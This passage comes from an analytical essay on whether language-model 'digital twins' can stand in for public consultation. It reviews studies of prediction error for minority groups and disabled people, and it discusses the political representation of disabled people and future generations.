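Gudiño-Rosero compared the filled-in sample with the small sample alone. A regression can also improve a small sample, so comparing the language model with a statistical method would be a fairer test. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a similar test. Imam fine-tuned a language model on published survey results for groups in about 40 European countries, and a company Imam founded sells that model. The statistical method started with the national result on a question and added the group's typical difference from the national result on earlier questions.

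On opinion surveys, the language model correctly predicted whether a group was above or below the national figure 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the statistical method. On questions held out of the training data, about 4.5% of the language model's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real ones, compared with 5.1% for the statistical method and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the whole nation. These gains are modest. When surveys repeated earlier questions, adding the group's last published gap to the new national figure was more accurate than the language model.

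All these methods started with the real national result for the question. Jang and colleagues had 640 simulated Koreans answer eight policy questions without that result, then compared the answers with national surveys, group by group. The average gap was 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons, the surveys showed one group favoring a position more than another. The simulated citizens matched the direction in 49 of these, reversed it in 51, and tied in the rest. None of the six models they tried, including GPT-6 models, got the direction right in a majority of comparisons.

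Imam also tested two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which got the direction right over 80% of the time when given the national figure and a few examples. The comparison with Korea is loose because the countries and questions differ, but it suggests that much of the accuracy came from the real survey data. A ministry that wants good predictions about embryo selection would probably have to survey people about it first.

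### Measuring the error for a group

An overall score can hide large mistakes about a particular group. *Group error* measures these directly:

group error = | predicted share of the group holding a view − share of the group that reports holding it |

Group error can vary even when accuracy, the percentage of individuals the model gets right, stays the same. Suppose a model predicts the views of 100 members of a group and gets 85 right, for an accuracy of 85%. If it mistook eight opponents for supporters and seven supporters for opponents, the mistakes almost cancel and the group error is 1 percentage point. If it mistook fourteen opponents for supporters and one supporter for an opponent, the group error is 13 points.

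Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors of the second sort. They studied 10,912 survey respondents who had voted for one of the two main candidates in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller open model Llama-3.1-8B, to predict each person's vote from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics.

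| Error in the predicted Democratic share, 2020 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Black voters | within 1 point | within 1 point |
| Native American voters | 13.5 points | 13.6 points |

Both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. With only 89 Native American voters, the exact size of the models' error for this group is uncertain, though the 95% interval excludes zero for both models. The group was 1.7% of the sample, so an error of 13.5 points among its members moves the overall result by about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect from the total.

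Larger groups had large errors too. Claude underestimated men's Democratic share by 8.5 to 10.6 points in the three elections and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points. In 2020, the real gap between women and men in the sample was about 5.5 points, but the predicted gap was about 20. Across the three elections, both models roughly tripled the gap. They also underestimated the Democratic share of voters without a college education every time. When Qi and colleagues told Claude only a person's gender, it assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other. Adding the rest of the profile reduced this stereotyping but did not eliminate it.

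Running a model several times doesn't reduce its errors the way asking more people reduces random error in a poll, because the model's errors aren't random. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters, so a majority vote among the runs repeated its mistakes.

### Attempts to correct the error

Withholding the characteristic that triggers a stereotype reduces some errors and increases others. For Claude in 2020, leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest gender error by 42%, and leaving education out cut the largest education error by 64%. But leaving race out moved Claude's prediction for Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases. The operator could not have used a general rule about sensitive information to decide to omit gender and keep race. Qi and colleagues could tell which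 omissions helped only because they already knew how each group had voted.

They also tried telling the models to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. With one run per voter, Claude's error rose from 12.4 points to 25.8 for Native Americans in 2020, and from 4 to 14 for Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 2012. The instruction treats a community as if it had one preference, which is the same mistake the model was already making. Accuracy went up slightly in both years, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

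An operator could subtract an error that is always in the same direction, as the errors for men and for less educated voters were. The errors for racial groups changed from one election to the next, and in 2016 Claude had no clear error for any of them. A correction based on one election could therefore have made the next prediction worse. A new question such as embryo selection has no earlier vote on which to base a correction.

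How much errors about a group affect the verdict depends on the aggregation rule. Under majority voting, mistakes about men can cancel out mistakes about women. They cancel less easily under a rule that adds up gains and losses, because some people have more at stake. That rule best protects a minority, but it is also the most sensitive to errors about that minority. In the country of 100 people, mistaking a mild opponent for a supporter moves the total by 2, while mistaking one of the 15 worst-affected people for a supporter moves it by 7.

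### How accurate digital twins are

If stereotyping comes from knowing too little about a person, more information should help. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of Americans who had each spent about 145 minutes answering over 500 questions. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from views on hiring by algorithm to willingness to share a news article.

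Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of additional answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they helped somewhat with ranking people, for example by how much they trust an algorithm. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

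Peng and colleagues also compared the average answer of all the twins with the average answer of all the people. The two differed by 0.352 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, this would be about 18 percentage points. It is also possible to work out how many randomly chosen people would give an equally precise answer. The average of *n* random answers has an expected squared error of 1/*n*, in squared standard deviations, so:

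0.352² = 0.124, and 1 ÷ 0.124 = 8 people

Peng and colleagues round this to about ten. Even eight is probably too high, because 0.352 is an average of absolute errors, and comparing it with the average absolute error of a random sample gives about five. Adding more twins doesn't help, since they tend to be wrong in the same direction. A truly random sample of people is hard to find, and some will refuse to answer, whereas questioning twins again costs almost nothing. Still, a town could learn more about what its residents think by telephoning twenty of them at random than by consulting thousands of twins of this quality.

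The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education, or strong political views. Their answers were also more favorable to technology than those of the people they copied. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. If that tendency extends to medicine, predicted verdicts on embryo selection would lean toward permitting it, though nobody has tested this. The main results used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

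### What interviews add

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results from longer accounts. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering topics from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants also filled in surveys, and answered the test questions again two weeks later. The revised version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5.

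| Information given to the model | Share of survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a reasonable ceiling, because people don't always give the same answers when asked again. The full twins closed about two thirds of the gap between predictions from demographic facts alone and that ceiling. They also reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, and between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6, no larger than the differences in people's own consistency. This partly answers Peng and colleagues' finding about poorer and less educated people, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The error in average answers fell from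 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16. By the same formula, that is the error expected from a random sample of about 39 people instead of 10.

The two sets of twins probably differ so much because they were asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, from other attitudes and life stories. They removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the interviews still revealed the answer to about one in ten of the rest. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. When Park and colleagues had the twins play economic games for money, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions.

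Embryo selection may be closer to the new situations. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, asked 46 adults to choose between courses of action in 25 moral dilemmas, after an AI system interviewed them in writing for about an hour. A model that read the full interviews predicted 40.0% of the choices correctly, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for always guessing the majority's answer. The sample was small, but the results rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types.

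Su and colleagues then had a second AI model check the transcripts behind each wrong prediction. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. A man might say he values both honesty and loyalty, for example, without saying which he would give up if he couldn't have both. Views on embryo selection are hard to predict for a similar reason, since people disagree largely over how much weight each consideration deserves.

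### Predicting opinion after discussion

A government might prefer to predict what people would think after hearing the arguments. In 2025, Fulay and colleagues called it an open question whether language models could simulate the result of a structured deliberation. Two tests from September 2026 suggest that the models tried so far cannot do this.

Jang and colleagues compared their simulated discussions with the 2017 Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. In the real panel, 57.0% of those who took a side favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after they studied the issue, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Six models generated digital twins from the records of 498 real respondents, and the twins' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. Reading a summary of both sides made twins from five of the six models less favorable to resuming,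 while the real people became slightly more favorable. After the simulated discussions, most twins from every model favored halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation.

All the models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly, so they failed even though the answer was in their training data. The discussion also had little effect. When each twin wrote three statements alone, without seeing what the others had said, the final shares differed from those of the discussions by at most 9 points. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Both could have made the results worse.

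*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compares simulated participants with the real ones in America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters received balanced briefings and deliberated. Afterward, the real participants were slightly less hostile toward the opposing party, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab had language models simulate the participants and gave them balanced briefings too. With GPT-5.1, the simulated participants became more hostile, by 0.50. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, their hostility fell five to seven times as much as that of the real participants. With DeepSeek V3, it barely changed.

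The simulated people read the briefings but did not deliberate, so the comparison isn't exact. More worrying is a control experiment in which Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects like the history of pasta. The simulated people still became less hostile, by 0.75 in both models tested, which is more than three times the effect that the whole event had on real people. If irrelevant articles can move simulated opinions this much, movement after a briefing is poor evidence that its arguments would persuade real people.

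### People who never answer

These tests all compare predictions with answers that people gave. Qi and colleagues excluded everyone who did not vote. Park and colleagues' participants belonged to a recruitment panel, spoke English and completed a two-hour interview. Peng and colleagues' participants had already completed four rounds of questions and returned to answer more. None of these groups closely resembles people who miss hearings and refuse to answer polls, such as a night-shift worker who does both.

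Suppose 40% of a group answers surveys, and 70% of those who answer want to permit embryo selection. Supporters who answered make up 28% of the group. The other 60% could all oppose permitting it or all support it, so true support is between 28% and 88%. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out. A more powerful model can't narrow the range unless someone assumes that the silent 60% resemble the people who answered, or supplies other evidence about them.

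Such evidence does exist for some decisions. The Massachusetts referendum gave at least a rough idea of the views of people who stayed away from housing meetings. For embryo selection, a ministry could draw a random sample of people who ignored its survey, send interviewers to their homes, pay them well for an hour, and compare their answers with the predictions. This would be a good but expensive test. It would also bring some of the missing people into the survey, which is worth doing whether or not the ministry uses a model.

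### Who supplies the data

The twins that performed best needed about two hours of conversation and a set of surveys from each person. Somebody who can't spare an evening for a hearing may not have two hours for an interviewer, and somebody who distrusts officials has reason not to tell them about her religion, health and arrests. Using twins might therefore reproduce external exclusion at an earlier stage. An auditor can check for this by calculating each group's representation ratio among the twins.

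The interview could be shorter than two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the accuracy that the full interview had added. Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time people spend teaching an AI system about themselves and how well it represents them. But even very light tasks attract few people. Fulay and colleagues report that when the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose from a short menu of voting policies, 2% of those eligible took part.

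Imam's approach learns from statistics that public bodies have already published, so it needs nothing more from individuals and avoids collecting sensitive personal data. However, it can only learn about groups that those bodies surveyed and reported separately. It also predicts percentages for whole groups, which do not show which members disagree with the majority.

A government would probably end up with twins of some citizens and only demographic facts about the rest. In Park and colleagues' figures, the model got 72.8% of answers right for people who gave an interview and completed the surveys. With demographic facts alone it got 60.4%, about one point better than giving everyone the most common answer. The government would therefore count something like the real opinions of people who supplied their data and mostly assign the majority's opinions to everyone else, while its total appeared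 to include everyone.

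## Disabled people: kept out of the process and misjudged by models

A predictor that defaults to the majority's opinion is a particular problem for disabled people, because the majority has often been wrong about their lives, as Oregon's wheelchair ratings showed. But disabled people have more reason than most to want an alternative to public processes, since laws, buildings and other people's assumptions keep many of them out.

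### Barriers to taking part

In many countries, a court can appoint a guardian to make decisions for an adult, who often then loses the right to vote. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Hold* (2025) reports that speakers at a day of UN discussions said the law still stops millions of people with intellectual disabilities from voting.

The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006, and by early 2026 it had 191 parties, according to Disability World. Under Article 12, disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, meaning the power to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognizes. The state must provide any help they need to use that power, and the help must respect their will and preferences. Article 29 requires states to let disabled people vote and stand for office on equal terms,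 to protect the secrecy of their votes, to make polling places and ballots accessible, and to let voters who want help choose who gives it.

The committee of experts that monitors the treaty reads these articles strictly. It advised one state to repeal constitutional provisions that kept people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities out of elections and referendums, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance. But an older UN treaty on civil and political rights has allowed some restrictions on the vote, so a government can cite one treaty against the other. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026) records that many states also entered reservations on legal capacity. It mentions first steps toward reform in Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain, and new guidance on Article 29 that the committee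 adopted in August 2026.

Disabled people who have the right to vote may still be unable to use it. Abdelmajid Makni, a member of the committee, observed Morocco's elections in 2016 and 2021 and found that 73% of polling stations were inaccessible to disabled people and that none had equipment for blind voters. Voters who can't mark the ballot themselves have to tell someone else their choice, so their vote is no longer secret.

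Accessible formats are harder to provide than ramps because people need different ones. The European Federation of Hard of Hearing People's *Contribution to the Draft General Comment on Participation* (2026) points out that deaf people who sign, hard of hearing people and deafblind people are not one group. A sign language interpreter doesn't help a man who lost his hearing at 60 and needs captions. Time limits exclude people too. A woman with cerebral palsy who types ten words a minute into a speech device could say only thirty words in a three-minute slot at a hearing.

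The social barrier is the assumption that disabled people can't decide. Speakers at the UN discussions reported that some families don't take disabled relatives to vote and institutions don't always offer residents the chance. The assumption also affects who holds office. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) found that judges with disabilities are significantly underrepresented across regions, so the courts that hear complaints about lost voting rights include few people who have faced the same barriers.

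### How large the gap is

The best figures on turnout come from the United States. For *Vote-By-Mail Regimes and the Disability Turnout Gap* (2026), McCarthy, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues surveyed 29,431 adults about the 2024 election and checked official voter files to see whether they had voted. Turnout was 55.7% among people with difficulty in at least one of six areas, such as seeing, walking or concentrating, and 63% among everyone else. Among people who were blind or had serious difficulty seeing, it was 44.7%.

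These figures give representation ratios of about 0.92 for disabled people as a whole and 0.74 for people with serious difficulty seeing, both well above the 0.56 for renters at Arlington's housing meetings. But voting is quicker than speaking at a hearing, and American law requires polling places to accommodate disabled voters. The survey was also online, so it probably missed many people in institutions or under guardianship.

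Estimates of the turnout gap between disabled and non-disabled people are too low when they rely on self-reported voting, because disabled respondents overstated their voting more than others did. Census data, which rely on self-reports, put the gap at 4.9 points in 2024. *Disability and Voting Accessibility in the 2022 Elections* (Schur, Kruse and Ameri, 2023) uses the same kind of data and reports that the gap in midterm elections fell from 4.8 points in 2018 to 1.5 in 2022, so the true gap in 2022 may have been wider.

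An auditor also has to decide who counts as disabled. About 31% of the 2024 respondents counted as disabled by the six standard questions, and 63% by a longer list of 24.

In Rutgers' *Disabled voters face turnout gap*, Douglas Kruse says that disabled people care about elections as much as anyone, so apathy doesn't seem to explain the turnout gap. Disabled people with jobs voted at almost the same rate as other people, while turnout among those without jobs was 5 points below that of the overall population. His co-author Lisa Schur suggests that isolation may be the reason. Practical obstacles also matter. Between 29% and 45% of disabled people, depending on the disability, had a problem while voting in 2024, compared with under 20% of people without a disability.

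In states that mail every registered voter a ballot, McCarthy and colleagues found much smaller gaps, and no detectable gap for many kinds of disability. These states differ from others in many ways, so the mailed ballots may not fully explain the smaller gaps. Every state already lets disabled people vote by mail if they apply, and some ask for a doctor's note. Removing the application may help people who have trouble with errands and paperwork. Moving housing meetings online in Massachusetts removed only the need to travel, and it barely changed who spoke.

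### The disability paradox

Many people with serious impairments rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this finding in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger concluded that quality of life depends on a balance of body, mind and spirit, and on harmony with other people and one's surroundings.

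That percentage alone doesn't show that outsiders are wrong, since almost half of these people gave a lower rating. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) offers a more direct comparison. This fact sheet, which the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled in consultation with the psychologist Carol Gill, cites a 1994 study of people paralyzed in all four limbs by a spinal injury. Of these, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency room staff thought their own would be if they had the same injury. The fact sheet also cites a comparison of 190 physically disabled people with 195 others that found no difference in mood or satisfaction with life. A campaign group will pick studies that suit it, but Oregon's figures on wheelchairs, which the state collected for a different purpose, support the same conclusion.

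Critics dispute that the finding is a paradox. Tom Koch's commentary *The illusion of paradox* (2000) replied to the original study. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, argues that the finding seems strange only to people who assume that a physically or cognitively restricted life must be less worthwhile. On this view, the fault is in the researchers' assumptions and questions, and disabled people's answers need no special explanation.

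A skeptic could reply that the ratings are hard to interpret because people adapt. Suppose two men each rate their life 8 out of 10, five years after a spinal injury. One has found work he likes and a flat he can move around in, so his life really has improved. The other has stopped expecting much and has changed his scale, so that an 8 now means nothing hurts. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask how they spend their days and what they would give up for a cure or a better flat. I think the evidence is enough to reject outsiders' guesses, but not to treat an impairment as making no difference, since a person can be content with her life and still want a lift in her building.

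The ratings also don't measure what disabled people think about embryo selection. A woman with a genetic condition may love her life and still want to spare her child the pain, or she may have a bad year and still consider selection an insult. Even exact information about how she feels about her life would not be enough for a model to predict her vote reliably.

The paradox matters for language models because doctors, relatives, journalists and charities write a great deal about disability, and a model that learns from their text may absorb their expectations. One study had models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 fill in questionnaires as disabled people, and the profiles showed lower life satisfaction, less education and lower incomes. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so not all of this is prejudice, but the models' answers on satisfaction resemble what outsiders expect.

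### Tests of how models portray disabled people

The questionnaire study appears in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026), which reports the opposite error in a different task. The researchers asked three models to imagine being a person with a disability and to write a social media post introducing themselves. The prompts combined six descriptions, such as "a person with blindness", with six topics, such as the day's activities. Running each prompt ten times on each model produced 1,080 posts. The researchers compared these with about 1,250 posts by disabled people on six Reddit forums.

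Software that scores the tone of a text rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of the real posts as negative. Another program detected signs of depression in almost half of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o-mini's, even when the prompt described a person with depression. Words such as "journey", "community" and "grateful" were more common in the models' posts, while "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" were more common in the real ones. The models' posts tended to tell a story in which a challenge leads to growth and then acceptance.

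Some of this difference comes from the comparison itself. People often go to a forum because something has gone wrong, about a sixth of the real posts came from a forum on depression, and people rarely complain when introducing themselves to strangers. So the real posts don't show that disabled people are mostly unhappy, a conclusion that would contradict the interviews and surveys. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. But Bombieri and colleagues' work does suggest that models can be too gloomy when they fill in a questionnaire and too cheerful when they write a post. An operator couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every answer.

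Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested whether models recognize ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. They collected 200 online comments, 175 of them ableist. They had 130 disabled people, 60 nondisabled people and four language models rate comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. The average ratings for the ableist comments were:

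| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Nondisabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

The averages hide large disagreements about particular comments. One comment told someone to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart". Disabled people rated its toxicity at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. Claude overrated the ableism of a comment that only explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, giving it 6.6 where disabled people gave it 1.33. A low overall error for the group would not rule out mistakes like these.

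Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They thought the models identified common kinds of ableism, but found the explanations vague, clinical and judgmental. When a commenter prayed for God to take away someone's wheelchair, Gemini called the remark extremely malicious. One participant thought people who say this may just not realize that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. The reviewers knew that a model had written the explanations, which may have led them to judge them more harshly. Even so, if a ministry asked a model for disabled people's reasons, it could get an argument they would reject even when they agree with the verdict.

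Participants in a simulated assembly also have to deal with each other. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment. In each run, they described one student as autistic and told the model that the others knew. Each student was the autistic one in 30 of the 120 runs. After each conversation, the researchers questioned the simulated students who had taken part.

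The simulated non-autistic students reported difficulties with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with a non-autistic partner 43%. They said they treated the autistic student differently in 77% of cases, but the autistic students hardly noticed any difference and rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10. In their comments, the autistic students came across as struggling, grateful and dependent on the others' patience. Many autism researchers think misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, but the simulation made it mainly the autistic student's problem. Some questions suggested autism as a cause, which probably encouraged these answers. The model was also small, and newer models have surpassed it.

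The contented answers would mislead officials checking for internal exclusion. If officials asked simulated autistic citizens whether other participants had listened to them, this model would probably output "yes" regardless of what had happened in the discussion.

### Whether more personal data would help

An operator could try to replace these stereotypes with data about actual disabled people, but many are careful about what they reveal. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Tazike and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans who use or used AI assistants. The interviewees mostly told an assistant what they needed without naming their diagnosis, for example by asking for places that a wheelchair can enter. They valued not having to repeat themselves, but disliked it when an assistant brought up their disability in an unrelated conversation. They wanted to control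 where the information came from, what it applied to, how long the company kept it and who could see it.

These users are few and experienced. A larger survey by the American Foundation for the Blind suggests that trust in the company matters a lot. 60% of respondents preferred an AI system to a human for reading sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would still prefer it if a technology company received the images. A government that wanted to build digital twins of disabled citizens would need much more data than images of a few letters.

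### People who cannot state a view in words

The hardest case is someone who can't state a view at all, even with help. Take an invented man of 30 with a profound intellectual disability, who doesn't speak, sign or point to pictures. He laughs at certain music and pushes away food he dislikes. The government is deciding whether to close his day center, and also whether parents may select embryos without his condition. Someone could speak for him in one of three ways:

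| Method | Evidence | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A guardian's judgment of his best interests | Medical and social reports, the guardian's knowledge of him, and general ideas of what makes a life go well | A court, if a relative or official brings a case |
| Best interpretation of his will and preferences | His past choices, gestures and reactions, as people who know him understand them | The man himself, by reacting differently; other supporters; an independent advocate |
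| AI prediction from his behavior | Recordings of his movements, sounds and heart rate, which carers have labeled with what they think he feels | Engineers with access to the data, and carers if they see the prediction |

A guardian who judges best interests asks what would be good for the man. She may overrule what he seems to want. This is sensible if he reaches for a hot pan, but it gives her own values a great deal of weight. Her own interests may also affect her choice, for example if she prefers a day center close to her job. Some legal systems don't allow such a judgment to decide a vote. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets other people decide many things in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity, but not how that person votes.

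Supported decision-making is meant to follow what the person wants. To find that out, a supporter might give him more time, take him to try out another center, or watch how he behaves with different staff. Sometimes even serious efforts fail. For those cases, the UN committee's first general comment on the treaty, in 2014, requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment of best interests. The supporter should then act on what the evidence suggests this man wants, even if she thinks he is wrong.

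Supporters of the man in the example may read their own views into his behavior without noticing. Something like this happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. When researchers in the 1990s showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers described what the helper had seen. The man's supporters should therefore each write down what they think his reactions mean before they compare notes, and treat the interpretation as weak if they disagree.

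An AI system could detect things his supporters miss, such as his heart rate rising whenever a particular carer is on duty, which that carer is unlikely to report. Staff can also test its prediction about the day center by taking him to a new one and seeing whether he settles. But the system learns what his signals mean from the carers' labels. If the carers regularly mistake fear for excitement, the system will repeat the mistake and seem accurate when anyone checks it against their labels. It would be useful as one more source of evidence for his supporters, who can question it.

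None of the three methods can infer the man's view on embryo selection from his fondness for music. He may have no view on it, and a system that produced one would be supplying somebody else's. A representative could still argue that the law might reduce the services he depends on or make people value him less. Officials should record that as the representative's argument about his interests rather than count it as his vote.

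### "Nothing about us without us"

Disability activists use this slogan to reject decisions that other people make for them. As an argument, it could run:

1. Disabled people know things about their lives that other people tend to get wrong.
2. Decisions made without this knowledge are likely to harm them.
3. People are entitled to take part in decisions that affect them, even if the result would be the same without them.
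4. Nobody else can supply this knowledge or use this entitlement for them.
5. So nobody should make decisions about disabled people without their participation.

The first premise has good support from Oregon's survey and the research on quality of life. For the second, the UN committee says in a draft *General comment on article 4.3 and 33.3* (2018) that the treaty is better and more relevant because disabled people helped negotiate and write it. This is the committee's opinion of its own founding document, but it is plausible. The third premise is moral, and anyone who uses the participation objection already accepts something like it.

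The fourth premise is the weakest, partly because "us" is so broad. Floyd Morris, a blind member of the UN committee, spent 23 years in Jamaica's senate and helped change the law so that deaf people could drive. He was speaking for people with a different disability from his own. Nondisabled people have sometimes spoken well for disabled people too. At a conference in Stockholm in 1967, when disabled people themselves had little place on international platforms, parents and allies of people with intellectual disabilities demanded their right to vote, marry and have children. If the parents had waited for disabled people to be present, the demand would have come later. So the premise is too strong, and it fails completely for the man who can't communicate a view.

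Defenders of prediction can build on this to argue that an imperfect model may be better than no consultation. Phutane and colleagues' ratings give some support, since three of the four models came closer than nondisabled people did to disabled people's average rating of toxicity, and two came closer on ableism. An official who has no disabled colleagues and consults nobody might do worse than one who uses a good model.

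But most disabled people are kept out by barriers such as a staircase, a form or a court order, and could say what they think if someone removed them. Officials could then ask them instead of using a model. Having a model could make officials less likely to ask, because a page of simulated disabled opinion may make them feel that the consultation is done. The case for using a model is stronger when there is no time to ask, or when officials use it to work out what to ask about.

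*NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) presents a tool along these lines for interface designers. A language model drafts a description of a task, such as booking a hotel, and the designer corrects it. A fixed program then steps through the task under different assumptions about attention and reading. In one example, the booking takes 399 simulated seconds with settings for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 373 with the standard ones. Beckefeld and Detjen set these values by judgment and don't claim to predict how a person with ADHD would behave. The tool marks the steps where someone might struggle, so that designers can check them with real users. Beckefeld and Detjen chose not to have it speak as a neurodivergent person. A ministry could similarly have a model list the objections that disabled people might raise to a draft law on embryo selection, then ask disabled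 people which of them they share and what the list left out.

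## Future generations: people who cannot be asked or checked

Officials can ask most disabled people for their views once someone removes a barrier such as a staircase, a form or a court order. But no reform can bring in people who haven't been born, so their representation ratio is 0 at every hearing, assembly and election. They may also have more at stake than anyone taking part, since a law on embryo selection could affect who lives in a country long after everyone who voted on it has died. Future people are therefore the clearest case for the participation objection, and counting them can reverse a verdict, as it did in the invented country of 100 people.

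A predictor also has the least evidence about future generations. Nobody can calculate its group error for the voters of 2090, because there are no reported views to compare with its predictions. A ministry can send interviewers to the homes of people who ignored its survey, but it can't interview people who haven't been born. Some of the voters of 2090 are at school now, and officials could ask them, but a girl's views at 15 are a poor guide to her views at 79.

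### Why their verdicts are so hard to predict

Future people may have very different values from ours. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, argues that scholars should study the future of values systematically, because values seem to vary so much across time and place. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, warns that the range of values people might come to hold is vast. A predictor trained on the text of 1700 would have learned from many writers who accepted slavery and few who condemned it, so its forecast of today's opinion would probably be badly wrong. By 2090, people might care less about intelligence because machines do most intellectual work, or they might think it cruel to leave a child's health to chance. A language model can argue for either view, but nobody has data on which is more likely.

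The decision can also shape the values of the people who live with it. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, give the example of the birth control pill, which transformed norms about premarital sex and women's work. Similarly, machines that kept the hearts and lungs of brain-dead patients working changed how doctors and patients thought about the ethics of ending life.

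Suppose a government is deciding whether to permit embryo selection. If it does, 80% of people in 2090 will approve, since many of them will have been selected as embryos or will have selected their own children. If it bans selection, 70% will approve of the ban, because they will have grown up thinking that decent countries don't allow it. Even a perfect predictor would find a majority in favor of either policy. Officials who ask what future people will think must therefore specify which policy they are assuming, but that is the choice they wanted help with. They could pick the policy with the higher approval figure, but this would favor whichever policy does more to make people approve of it.

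The philosopher Derek Parfit described a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so a policy that changes when people have children, or with whom, also changes which people will exist. Most policies do this through a long chain of small effects, but embryo selection does it directly. Suppose a couple has five embryos. Under a ban, the clinic transfers the first, and they have Anna, who later develops Crohn's disease. If the law permits selection, the clinic transfers the third, and they have Ben, who stays healthy. Anna can't complain that the ban made her life worse, because without it she would never have existed, and she is glad to be alive. Parfit still thought one outcome could be worse than another even if it was worse for nobody, and philosophers continue to argue about how to justify that.

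Because of the non-identity problem, there is no fixed list of future people whose verdicts a predictor could estimate. A change in who is born can also look like a change of mind. Suppose the 15 strongest opponents in the invented country live with the trait, and permission reduces their number to 3. If the 12 people born in place of the others split the way everyone without the trait does, support rises from 60% to about 68% without anyone changing their mind.

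### Interests are safer to predict than verdicts

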